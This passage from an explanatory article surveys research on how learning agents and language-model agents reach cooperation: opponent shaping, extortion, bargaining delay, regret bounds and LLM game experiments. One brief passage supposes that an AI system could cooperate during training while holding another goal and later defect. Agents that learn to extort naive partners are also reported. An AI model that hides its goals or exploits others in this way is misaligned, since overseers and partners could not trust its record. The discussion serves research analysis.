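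*b*(*q* + *rx*) − *cx* = *bq* + (*br* − *c*)*x*.

So A gains by cooperating more often if B's degree of reciprocity is above *c*/*b*, and loses if it is below. Wolfe and Plotkin mostly set *b* to 1 and *c* to 1/2. If B cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% after defection, A gives up 0.5 with each extra act of cooperation and gets back 0.7. If B's rates are 60% and 40%, A gets back only 0.2.

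The main simulations began with 2,500 agents with random strategies. At every step, each agent played all the others, and then all of them simultaneously adjusted *p* and *q* in the direction that most improved their own average payoff. An agent's learning rate determined how far it moved. When every agent had a rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it approached generous tit for tat, with *p* close to 1 and *q* close to 1/2. With those strategies, agents earn nearly the highest payoff the whole population could achieve. In this game, 1/2 is also the highest *q* that still deters defection, by the same reasoning that gave a limit of 1/3 with the usual payoffs.

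The cooperative population went through four stages:

1. Forgiveness collapsed. Random strategies have an average degree of reciprocity of zero, so at first everyone gained by cooperating less. The fast learners soon defected almost all the time, while the slow ones had barely moved. Constant defectors almost never cooperate, so an agent that faces them has little reason to change how it responds to cooperation. The slow learners therefore lost their forgiveness but kept much of their reciprocity.
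2. For a while nobody forgave, and agents differed only in reciprocity. Many were constant defectors, but some of the slow learners were now close to tit for tat.
3. Reciprocity spread. The agents near tit for tat did well with one another, which made it worthwhile to reciprocate more. Once enough partners were above the *c*/*b* threshold, forgiving paid too.
4. The population settled. When average forgiveness approached 1/2, a few agents began to exploit it by reciprocating less. The rest became less forgiving, exploitation stopped paying, and the swings died down.

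With equal learning rates, the population reached the unforgiving stage with a higher average reciprocity but without the few very reciprocal agents. This difference determined the outcome, even when Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates from this point on. The varied population still reached generous tit for tat with equal, sufficiently low rates, and the uniform population still ended in defection with varied rates.

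They also prove conditions under which an unforgiving population must move towards defection or towards tit for tat. Suppose it contains only constant defectors and agents that play tit for tat. If more than about a third play tit for tat, even a constant defector gains by reciprocating more, and everyone moves to tit for tat as long as forgiveness stays at its minimum. But the simulated population started to forgive before it met this condition, so the evidence for the rest of its path to cooperation comes from the simulation rather than the proof.

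Generous tit for tat is a fragile equilibrium. Its degree of reciprocity is exactly *c*/*b*, so an agent whose partners all use it earns the same whatever it does, and an agent that deviates has no incentive to return. In 500 simulated shocks for each kind of population, every agent returned to full reciprocity when learning rates differed between agents, and none did when they were equal. Cooperation in the mixed populations was therefore stable in the sense that it resumed after a shock, though small disturbances could temporarily break it.

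Varied learning rates do not always lead to cooperation. No amount of variety helps if the benefit of cooperating is too small relative to the cost, and results were mixed in populations of ten. Small random errors in the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but they did not have this effect on an isolated pair.

Different learning rates can prevent two agents from cooperating. Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023), in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled pairs that learn to predict how each round follows from the last. Identical agents always ended up cooperating. Both defected until they had learned that this led only to mutual defection, and then both tried cooperating in the same round. If one learned faster, it tried cooperating alone, was exploited and went back to defecting. Many such pairs never recovered.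 A slow learner in a large population can sustain reciprocity for others, but in a pair it may fail to respond when its partner tries cooperating.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed changing the learning rule itself. Their method, LOLA, was the first to have each agent try to influence what its partner learns, an approach now called opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define A's and B's strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run payoffs. A naive learner updates its strategy by

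θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent expects B to take a naive step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and tries to maximise the payoff it will get after that step. For small steps, this adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in A's strategy would alter the direction in which B learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much A would gain if B moved that way. If A reciprocates more, B gains more from cooperating, so B learns to cooperate more and A benefits. The extra term can therefore lead A towards reciprocity when naive learning would not.

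Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for steady cooperation. These are an agent's average payoffs against each kind of partner, from a separate set of runs:

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive agent** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever method its partner uses. A version that expects its partner to use LOLA earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so Foerster and colleagues found no sign of an arms race in which agents anticipate each other ever more deeply. They did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

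In the Coin Game, an agent does not hurt its partner by taking coins of its own colour. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had direct access to their partner's parameters. The share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from the partner's behaviour.

LOLA is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. COLA corrects this assumption. *LOQA* (2024) mentions another successor, SOS, which blends LOLA with a more stable update.

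*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule. The agent plays a long series of games against a partner that updates its strategy between games. It remembers the whole series, and training rewards it for its total payoff across the series, so it can learn by trial and error how its actions change the partner's strategy. In a group that also included naive learners, agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

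Learning-aware agents also cooperated in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two agents pick apples that grow faster when one of them cleans a nearby river. Each gains by leaving the cleaning to the other, and either can temporarily freeze its rival. The learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods.

### When shaping becomes extortion

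The same agents drew naive learners into cooperating and then took advantage of them to get more than an equal share. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can do this systematically.

Suppose that A wants its gain over mutual defection to be three times B's. With the usual payoffs, A can enforce that ratio in the long run by cooperating with these probabilities:

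| Previous round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

B's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives B an average of about 1.91 and A about 3.73. If B always defects, both get 1. A partner that simply learns which actions raise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate, even though A gets more.

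Two agents that both use this strategy do badly, because neither cooperates after mutual defection, so they get stuck there. Each would gain by giving in a little. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents that had learned to extort naive partners became cooperative when they trained against each other. In mixed groups, the naive partners made it profitable to move away from constant defection, and the learning-aware partners made it unprofitable to hold out for extortion. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

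This also explains when LOLA leads to cooperation. Agents cooperated when they anticipated a few steps of their partner's learning. When they anticipated many steps, both tried to extort the other and earned little.

Training that produces fair dealing between equals can thus also produce agents that exploit simpler ones. This exploitation does not necessarily leave the simpler agents worse off. In CleanUp-lite, naive agents did more than their share of the cleaning but still earned more than they did against agents trained by earlier methods.

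### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used sequence models, the family of neural networks that includes language models, instead of separate naive and learning-aware agents. These networks can adapt to what they have seen so far in a game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning.

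Weis and colleagues trained agents to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed, randomly chosen strategy. The agents had to infer from the play which kind they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms. When the researchers instead identified the opponent at the start, or trained the agents only against each other, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

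To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise its opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within games and from one round of training to the next. They cooperated because both adapted quickly and could therefore be exploited.

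Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could come to cooperate in this way, since their training already exposes them to many kinds of behaviour. Their evidence comes from small networks playing one game with a carefully chosen mix of opponents. Outside the laboratory, an agent might mostly deal with partners that adapt to it but cannot shape its behaviour in return, such as simple purchasing bots. It would then have little reason to move from extortion to cooperation.

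### Agents that reason about each other's strategies

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks whether agents could reach an equilibrium by reasoning during play, without special training. Kang's agent keeps a list of strategies its partner might be using and updates their probabilities after every round. It draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays the best long-run response to it. Kang thinks this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because their outputs are partly random.

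The randomness matters less as the agent learns. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two such draws would differ. This limit is 0.18 if the agent gives one strategy a 90% chance and another 10%, and falls to about 0.02 if the chances are 99% and 1%.

If all the agents reason this way, their play eventually comes and stays arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The proof assumes that:

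- everyone sees all past actions;
- each agent's list is finite and includes the strategy its partner is really using;
- experience eventually rules out any strategy on the list that would call for a different response;
- the agents carry out the plans they choose;
- the game is not one of a class in which learning and optimising conflict, which includes rock-paper-scissors.

Requiring the true strategy to be on the list is demanding because the partner is learning too, so its strategy includes its whole method of forming beliefs and reacting to them. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agents take to reach equilibrium, and it allows permanent mutual defection as well as cooperation. Kang proves that agents that only predict the partner's next move and respond to that prediction instead reach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defection.

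Kang tested three ways of using the same model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games, with two copies playing each other. The model either chose an action directly, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, predicted the partner's next move first, or inferred the partner's strategy and compared long-run plans by simulation. These are the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over rounds 190–200 of 20 runs:

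| Procedure | Play fitted some equilibrium | Play fitted the cooperative plan | Cooperative plan, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict the next move | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Infer the strategy and plan | 100% | 99.5% | 72.7% |

In the first column of results, mutual defection counted as a success. In the other two, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. In the last column, agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations. The results were similar in the other four games.

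In the experiment, planning ahead helped the model carry out a cooperative arrangement that it already expected. This does not show that agents would find such an arrangement on their own, which is the harder problem when the game has many equilibria. The successful procedure also relied on added software that simulated the plans and compared their payoffs.

### From small games to large agents

In all these experiments, researchers gave the learners a fixed set of actions, usually only two. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making a company grow, would have to judge for itself whether a partner's price change or delayed delivery was a defection. Two agents that reciprocate perfectly can still retaliate against each other if they judge such acts differently.

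Small games also leave out the most dangerous moves. None of the learners could bankrupt its partner, hide a defection or copy itself. In Wiseman's model of price wars, being able to eliminate a rival was enough to destroy cooperation between patient firms. A learner that found such an option might never return to reciprocity.

An agent's only goal in these games is its payoff. A large AI system might learn during training that cooperation brings reward and yet acquire some other goal. Its record of cooperating would then be weak evidence of what it would do once it worked out that defecting served that goal better.

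Mistakes in a simulation also do little harm. In Wolfe and Plotkin's cooperative population, cooperation first collapsed, and the agents did not all reach full reciprocity until step 5,800. Powerful agents that learned in the same way might do irreversible damage long before their cooperation recovered.

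## How long do agents take to reach cooperation?

How much damage agents do before they cooperate depends on how long they take, which researchers measure in different ways. They use calendar time in theories of bargaining, rounds in theories of repeated play, and steps in theories of learning. A step is one adjustment to an agent's strategy and may follow a single round or millions of them. Computer scientists count the messages agents have to exchange. Faster hardware can shorten the time by one measure without changing it by another.

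### Bargaining over the terms

Before they cooperate, agents may have to agree on how to divide the gains. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two bargainers who take turns to propose a split of a prize worth 1. Each refusal costs time, so both value the prize at only δ times as much when the next offer comes. Let *x* be the share that a proposer can get. The responder could refuse, become the proposer and get *x* in the next round, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δ*x* and keeps the rest:

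*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, A proposes about 0.53 for itself and 0.47 for B. B accepts at once because both can work out in advance how the whole negotiation would go.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, added a small chance that either bargainer is stubborn, meaning it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An AI agent whose operator has fixed its minimum price would be an example. A flexible bargainer can then gain by pretending to be stubborn, so the negotiation becomes a contest over who gives in first.

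Suppose A and B each demand 0.6, each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and both discount the future at rate *r*. An agent that gives in gets 0.4.

1. By waiting, A loses interest on the 0.4 it could have had, which costs it 0.4*r* per unit of time.
2. If B gives in at a rate λ, waiting earns A an extra 0.2 whenever that happens, or 0.2λ per unit of time.
3. In equilibrium these are equal, because otherwise A would either give in at once or wait for certain. So λ = 2*r*, and the same holds for A.
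4. The chance that an agent has not yet given in is e^(−2*rt*) at time *t*. Stubborn agents never give in, so this chance can't fall below 1%. It reaches 1% when *t* = ln(100)/(2*r*), or about 2.3/*r*.

Any agent still holding out at that point is certainly stubborn. If both are, which happens once in 10,000 negotiations, they never agree.

For the agent described earlier, with an *r* of about 0.03 a day, the longest possible delay before an agreement is 77 days. Most delays are much shorter because either side may give in, and half of all negotiations end within six days. Even so, each flexible agent expects a payoff of only 0.4, the same as if it gave in immediately. An immediate equal split would give it 0.5.

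Faster thinking alone does not shorten the delay. Abreu and Gul prove that once both sides can make offers frequently, the outcome no longer depends on who makes offers when. Agents that negotiate a thousand times faster would still take up to 77 days, because the delay depends on how much they lose by waiting each day. If *r* were ten times higher, the longest delay would fall to about eight days, but the agents would lose ten times as much each day and would still expect 0.4 each.

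More modest demands help. Suppose B asks for only 0.55 while A still asks for 0.6. By the same calculation, A gives in at a rate of about 2.7*r* and B at 3*r*. B's refusals are then stronger evidence of stubbornness than A's, since a flexible B would have given in sooner. This puts A in the weaker position, and in equilibrium it gives in immediately 40% of the time. B's expected payoff rises to 0.46 and A's to 0.45. If the chance of stubbornness is one in a million instead of 1%, A gives in immediately 78% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rarer, except when the two sides are exactly matched, as when both demand 0.6.

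*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys other ways to reduce delay. If each agent could get 0.45 from somebody else, it would leave once it was convinced that its partner was stubborn. Pretending to be stubborn would then be pointless, so flexible agents would agree on an equal split at once. A mediator can also help by asking each side privately whether it would accept a deal and announcing the deal only if both say yes. This works only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have accepted. A deadline is less useful, since agreements then tend to come either at the start or just before it.

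Experiments with people only partly support the theory. In one, participants bargained without knowing whether they faced another person or a computer that insisted on a fixed share. They copied the computer's demand more often than participants who knew they were facing people. But many still asked for half, and agreements took longer than Abreu and Gul's theory predicts. When another experiment let participants leave for an outside option, fewer made aggressive demands, but the results were no more efficient because too many left.

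### Spread through a population

Cooperation can also spread without negotiation, if agents or their operators copy whichever strategies do well. Suppose agents meet in pairs for matches of ten rounds, with the usual payoffs, and each plays either tit for tat or constant defection. Two agents playing tit for tat get 30 each, and two defectors get 10 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while its partner gets 9.

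If a share *x* of the population plays tit for tat, the average scores are:

- tit for tat: 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x*;
- constant defection: 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*.

Tit for tat does better when 17*x* > 1, so it spreads if more than 1/17 of the population (about 6%) plays it and dies out below that share.

The replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection, gives the speed. It assumes that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the population's average. Here that means

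d*x*/d*t* = *sx*(1 − *x*)(17*x* − 1),

where *s* is the extra growth that a strategy gains from each point of advantage. If *s* is 1% a day, tit for tat takes this long to reach 99% of the population:

| Starting share | Days to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| 5% | never |
| 6% | 457 |
| 10% | 130 |
| 20% | 68 |
| 50% | 36 |

A population that starts just above the threshold of 1/17 spends most of its time near it, because the two strategies score almost the same there. Each time the gap between the starting share and the threshold is halved, cooperation takes about 74 days longer to spread.

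Longer matches lower the threshold, which is 1/(2*m* − 3) for matches of *m* rounds. For a hundred rounds, it is one agent in 197. Clustering also helps tit for tat spread. In ten-round matches, even a tiny share of agents playing it can spread if more than one in 21 of their matches is with each other, because their average score then exceeds the defectors' 10.

The calculation leaves out every other strategy. An agent that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 against tit for tat, so it would spread next, and defection could then move to earlier and earlier rounds. The equation also leaves out chance, which in a small population could push tit for tat above the threshold or eliminate it.

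The number of days in the table depends on *s*, which measures how quickly operators notice that a strategy is doing badly and replace it. Ten rounds between software agents might take a fraction of a second, but if operators review their agents once a quarter, cooperation will spread over years.

### How fast learning converges

Agents that learn can adjust their own strategies without waiting for an operator. Theorists often judge these agents by their regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned in total by playing the same action in every round, choosing the best such action and keeping the other agents' moves unchanged. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, regret per round shrinks to zero.

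A classic rule called Hedge, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well, keeps regret to about √*T* against any opponents at all. Agents that learn alongside each other can do better, because if everyone changes gradually, the next round will resemble the last. "Optimistic" rules exploit this by treating the latest payoffs as a forecast. These are the best guarantees over time for each agent in games with any number of players:

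| Year | Growth of total regret | Average regret after *T* rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge (1990s) | √*T* | 1/√*T* |
| 2015 | *T*^(1/4) | 1/*T*^(3/4) |
| 2021 | (log *T*)⁴ | (log *T*)⁴/*T* |
| 2022 | log *T* | (log *T*)/*T* |
| 2026 | constant | 1/*T* |

In 2025, Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, kept the log *T* rate while making it far less sensitive to the number of actions. Their agents learn more slowly when they are doing much better than any fixed action would have done. Three groups working independently then reached a constant in 2026. One of them, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, used forecasts that look further back in time as the number of players grows. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret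 in Games*, needed only the previous round. With payoffs between 0 and 1, *n* players and at most *d* actions each, their rule keeps every player's total regret below

96√*n*(2 + log *d*),

however long the game lasts. For two agents with two actions each, that is about 366, so average regret is certain to be below 1% of the payoff range after about 37,000 rounds. It may get there much sooner. To cut the guaranteed error by a further factor of ten, these agents need ten times as many rounds, whereas agents using Hedge need a hundred times as many.

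The constant guarantee holds only if every agent uses the rule and learns, after each round, exactly what each of its actions would have earned on average. No rule can guarantee better than about √*T* against arbitrary opponents.

Low regret also leads only to a weak kind of equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents' moves may depend on each other and no agent could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. In a correlated equilibrium, which is more demanding, each agent receives a private recommendation and has no reason to do anything else even after seeing it. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives a rule that approaches correlated equilibrium at a rate of (log *T*)/*T* and doesn't require knowing in advance how large the payoffs can be. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*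 (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) achieves the same rate for coarse correlated equilibrium in games where the situation changes as agents act.

Nash equilibrium has no comparable guarantee. Soleymani and colleagues cite proofs that no simple learning rule reaches it in every game if each agent adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs.

Fast convergence does not mean fast cooperation either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always earns an agent at least 1 point less than defecting against the same move, or 0.2 less when the payoffs run from 0 to 1. Each act of cooperation therefore adds at least 0.2 to the agent's regret. If its total regret can never exceed 366, it can cooperate only about 1,830 times on average, however long the game lasts. A better learning guarantee, which sets a lower limit on regret, would lower this limit on cooperation too.

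This result comes from how regret is defined. Regret compares an agent's payoff with what it could have earned by playing differently while its partner made the same moves. If two agents play tit for tat and cooperate in every round, each appears to have a regret of 2 per round, because it could have earned 5 instead of 3 by defecting. But if either had defected, the other would have retaliated.

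Agents could avoid this mistake by learning which strategy to use for a whole match. If they choose between tit for tat and constant defection for ten rounds at a time, two agents playing tit for tat score 30 each, and two defectors score 10 each. When a defector plays against tit for tat, the defector scores 14 and the other agent scores 9. These scores make the choice a Stag Hunt, with one cooperative and one competitive equilibrium. A learning rule may converge quickly to either equilibrium, so its speed doesn't indicate which one it will reach.

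A partner that plans ahead can manipulate agents that minimise only ordinary regret, as *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) notes. Agents resist this if they also minimise swap regret, which counts what they would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it. Minimising swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium but is harder, especially when agents have many actions.

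Even when learning agents do reach cooperation, the number of rounds they take may depend mostly on their learning rate, which the developer chooses. In the model by Demekas and colleagues, the number of rounds before identical agents settle into cooperation is inversely proportional to this rate, so doubling the rate halves the number of rounds. The agents spend about two thirds of those rounds defecting and the rest switching back and forth.

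How long Q-learners take to cooperate depends mainly on how quickly they stop trying random actions. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pairs of Q-learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the chance of a random action after *t* rounds was e^(−β*t*). With β at 0.0001, that chance falls to 1% after about 46,000 rounds, and with a β ten times smaller it takes 460,000. The agents learned to cooperate, but after a million rounds those that stopped exploring early had earned about 17% more in total than slower ones that came closer to full cooperation. Grondin and colleagues note that a prisoner who learned this way would spend many lifetimes in prison before cooperating.

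### How much agents have to tell each other

Agents could try to avoid this trial and error by exchanging information and working out an equilibrium directly. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) considers *n* agents that each have two actions and at first know only their own payoffs. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, whether or not the equilibrium involves randomising.

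For equilibria in which agents don't randomise, the proof starts from a known problem in which two people each hold a list of items chosen from 2ⁿ possibilities and want to know whether any item is on both lists. In the worst case they have to exchange about 2ⁿ bits. Hart and Mansour turn this into a game between two teams, in which each item stands for one combination of all the agents' actions. If the agents' combination is on a team's list, everyone in that team gets the highest payoff. If it is not, two members of the team play a game in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. An equilibrium therefore exists only if some combination is on both lists. A quick way to find the equilibrium would also let the two people compare their lists quickly, which is impossible.

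If *n* agents communicate only through their moves, each sends one bit a round, so they need about 2ⁿ/*n* rounds to reach cooperation. At a thousand rounds a second, 30 agents would take about ten hours and 50 agents about 700 years. Running a thousand times faster would let only about ten more agents reach cooperation in the same time.

Hart and Mansour left open whether agents could save time by settling for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)* (Babichenko, 2019) reports that this also takes exponentially many bits if the approximation must be very close. The proofs cover errors of around a millionth of the payoff range or less. With two players, a few simple messages are enough if each player accepts missing out on up to 38% of the range. It is unknown where between these two error levels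 the problem becomes hard.

These bounds are less discouraging when the game has a simple structure. Suppose each of 100 agents has two actions and is affected only by its own choice and those of three neighbours. Sixteen numbers then describe each agent's payoffs, so the agents can exchange all 1,600 and compute an equilibrium. This can still be slow, but it requires no further messages.

In a potential game, whenever an agent improves its own payoff, a single quantity rises by the same amount. The agents can take turns making improvements of at least 1% of the payoff range until none of them can find another. According to Babichenko, 100 agents would need at most 20,000 such improvements. At about 100 bits each, that is roughly two million bits, versus a worst case of around 2¹⁰⁰ for games without this structure. Reaching an exact equilibrium can take exponentially long even in potential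 games.

A mediator that gives each agent a private recommendation can also reduce the communication needed, because it can aim for a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mansour show that the number of bits then grows only as a power of *n*. In their procedure, all the agents run the same algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a set of strategies. Each agent announces what it would earn on average from the proposal, and the algorithm uses these figures to make the next proposal. A mediator could run the algorithm for them and then draw the recommendations. In Bach or Stravinsky, it could toss a coin to choose a concert and send both agents there, which gives each an average of 1.5.

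The procedure assumes that agents report their payoffs honestly, but an agent might lie to get a better recommendation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so a mediator that only recommends actions can't produce cooperation. Cooperation would require a mediator with the power to act for the agents, or a contract between them.

### Why the clocks do not convert

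The available measurements come from very different settings:

| Agents | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced students in 60-second continuous games (Friedman and Oprea) | The median pair cooperated for 89% of the game | All but about 7 seconds |
| Students in repeated games where cooperation was risk-dominant (Dal Bó and Fréchette) | First-round cooperation rose from 47% to 71% | More than 100 rounds |
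| Pairs of Q-learners (Grondin and colleagues) | Agents learned to cooperate | Runs of about a million rounds |
| 2,500 gradient learners (Wolfe and Plotkin) | All agents reached full reciprocity | 5,800 learning steps |
| Six language models with contracts, mediation or repetition (Tewolde and colleagues) | Selection made cooperation almost complete | Within 1,000 steps of selection |

These agents can't be meaningfully ranked by speed because their steps are not comparable. One of Wolfe and Plotkin's steps involves about three million pairings of agents. They calculate each pairing's long-run average payoff directly, so a pairing doesn't correspond to any particular number of rounds. A step of selection among language models could take a day or a year, depending on how often operators switch models.

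We can't convert rounds into days without knowing how long an agent takes to act and to see what its partner did. Converting messages into days is no easier, because Hart and Mansour count only the bits that agents send, not the computation between messages.

Even when the length of a round is known, the number of rounds needed may change as agents get faster. If a pair of learners needs 100,000 rounds, halving the length of each round halves the wait, provided that each round still gives the agents equally good information. But in Abreu and Gul's model, halving the length of each round leaves the delay at up to 77 days and doubles the number of offers that the agents can refuse.

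## Do language-model agents cooperate when they are tested?

Language models can cooperate from the first round, without the long trial and error that Q-learners need, probably because they were trained on so much human writing about how people deal with each other. It is harder to tell whether they cooperate because they expect to gain or because they are repeating a familiar pattern. Only an agent that is repeating a pattern will keep cooperating when the incentives change. Researchers try to separate the two explanations by varying the payoffs, the partners and what the agents know.

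### Playing with people

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Most knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the rest played each other. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing (δ = 0.8). With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.35 and risk-dominant if δ is at least 0.65, so both conditions held.

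| Partner | Chat | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every condition, with or without chat. After that it played much like tit for tat, rarely defecting first, but it retaliated for longer than people did once a person had defected. Chat therefore mainly changed how people played. Promises can help players settle on a cooperative equilibrium in a repeated game, and one conversation was enough to do so here.

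People also seem to have used different strategies with the AI than with each other. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Tit for tat was the most common strategy with human partners. These estimates are uncertain because GPT-5.2 defected so rarely that few people had anything to retaliate against. If so many people would cooperate unconditionally, a less cooperative model could exploit them.

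The sessions without chat took place at a different university from those in which people chatted with GPT-5.2, which weakens the comparison. Anwar and Georgalos used the same software and instructions at both universities and don't expect the location to have mattered.

### Habit or calculation?

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in a game about a shared danger. Six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each agent can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability *p* that all the agents lose everything they have kept.

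If all agents pay their fair share of the target, 20 units, each has 20 left. If nobody pays, each agent can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if *p* is above 1/2, and paying achieves nothing if *p* is zero.

The original instructions did not tell the agents what to aim for. Under them, every model except Grok 4.20 paid close to the fair share at every level of risk above zero, and every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then reworded the instructions neutrally and added that only the agent's own payoff mattered. These are the average amounts that each agent paid in groups of six copies:

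| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once they had a goal, most models stopped wasting money when there was no risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk. A strong dislike of gambling can't explain why an agent pays when there is no risk, though it could explain paying 20 units to avoid a 10% risk. When asked separately which plan earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, yet in play they paid about the same regardless, so the problem was not always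 a failure to understand the game.

Contributing exactly the fair share also leaves a group with no margin for error. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Huynh and colleagues replaced one agent with Qwen, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could make up the shortfall because they contributed more than they needed to. Some models took advantage of these extra contributions. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

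Within any one group, the agents that pay less earn more. Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, copying favoured Gemini's fair-share play at moderate and high risk, but still favoured Qwen at low risk.

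### Longer memories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer memory often hurts cooperation. In theory it should not, because a record of past behaviour makes reciprocity possible and an agent can always ignore a record it doesn't need. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term reward and varied how many past rounds they could see, from 0 to 80.

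In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other 10 it stayed at 95% or more, leaving aside the very shortest histories. These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Game and model | 0 rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
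| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-4-Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |

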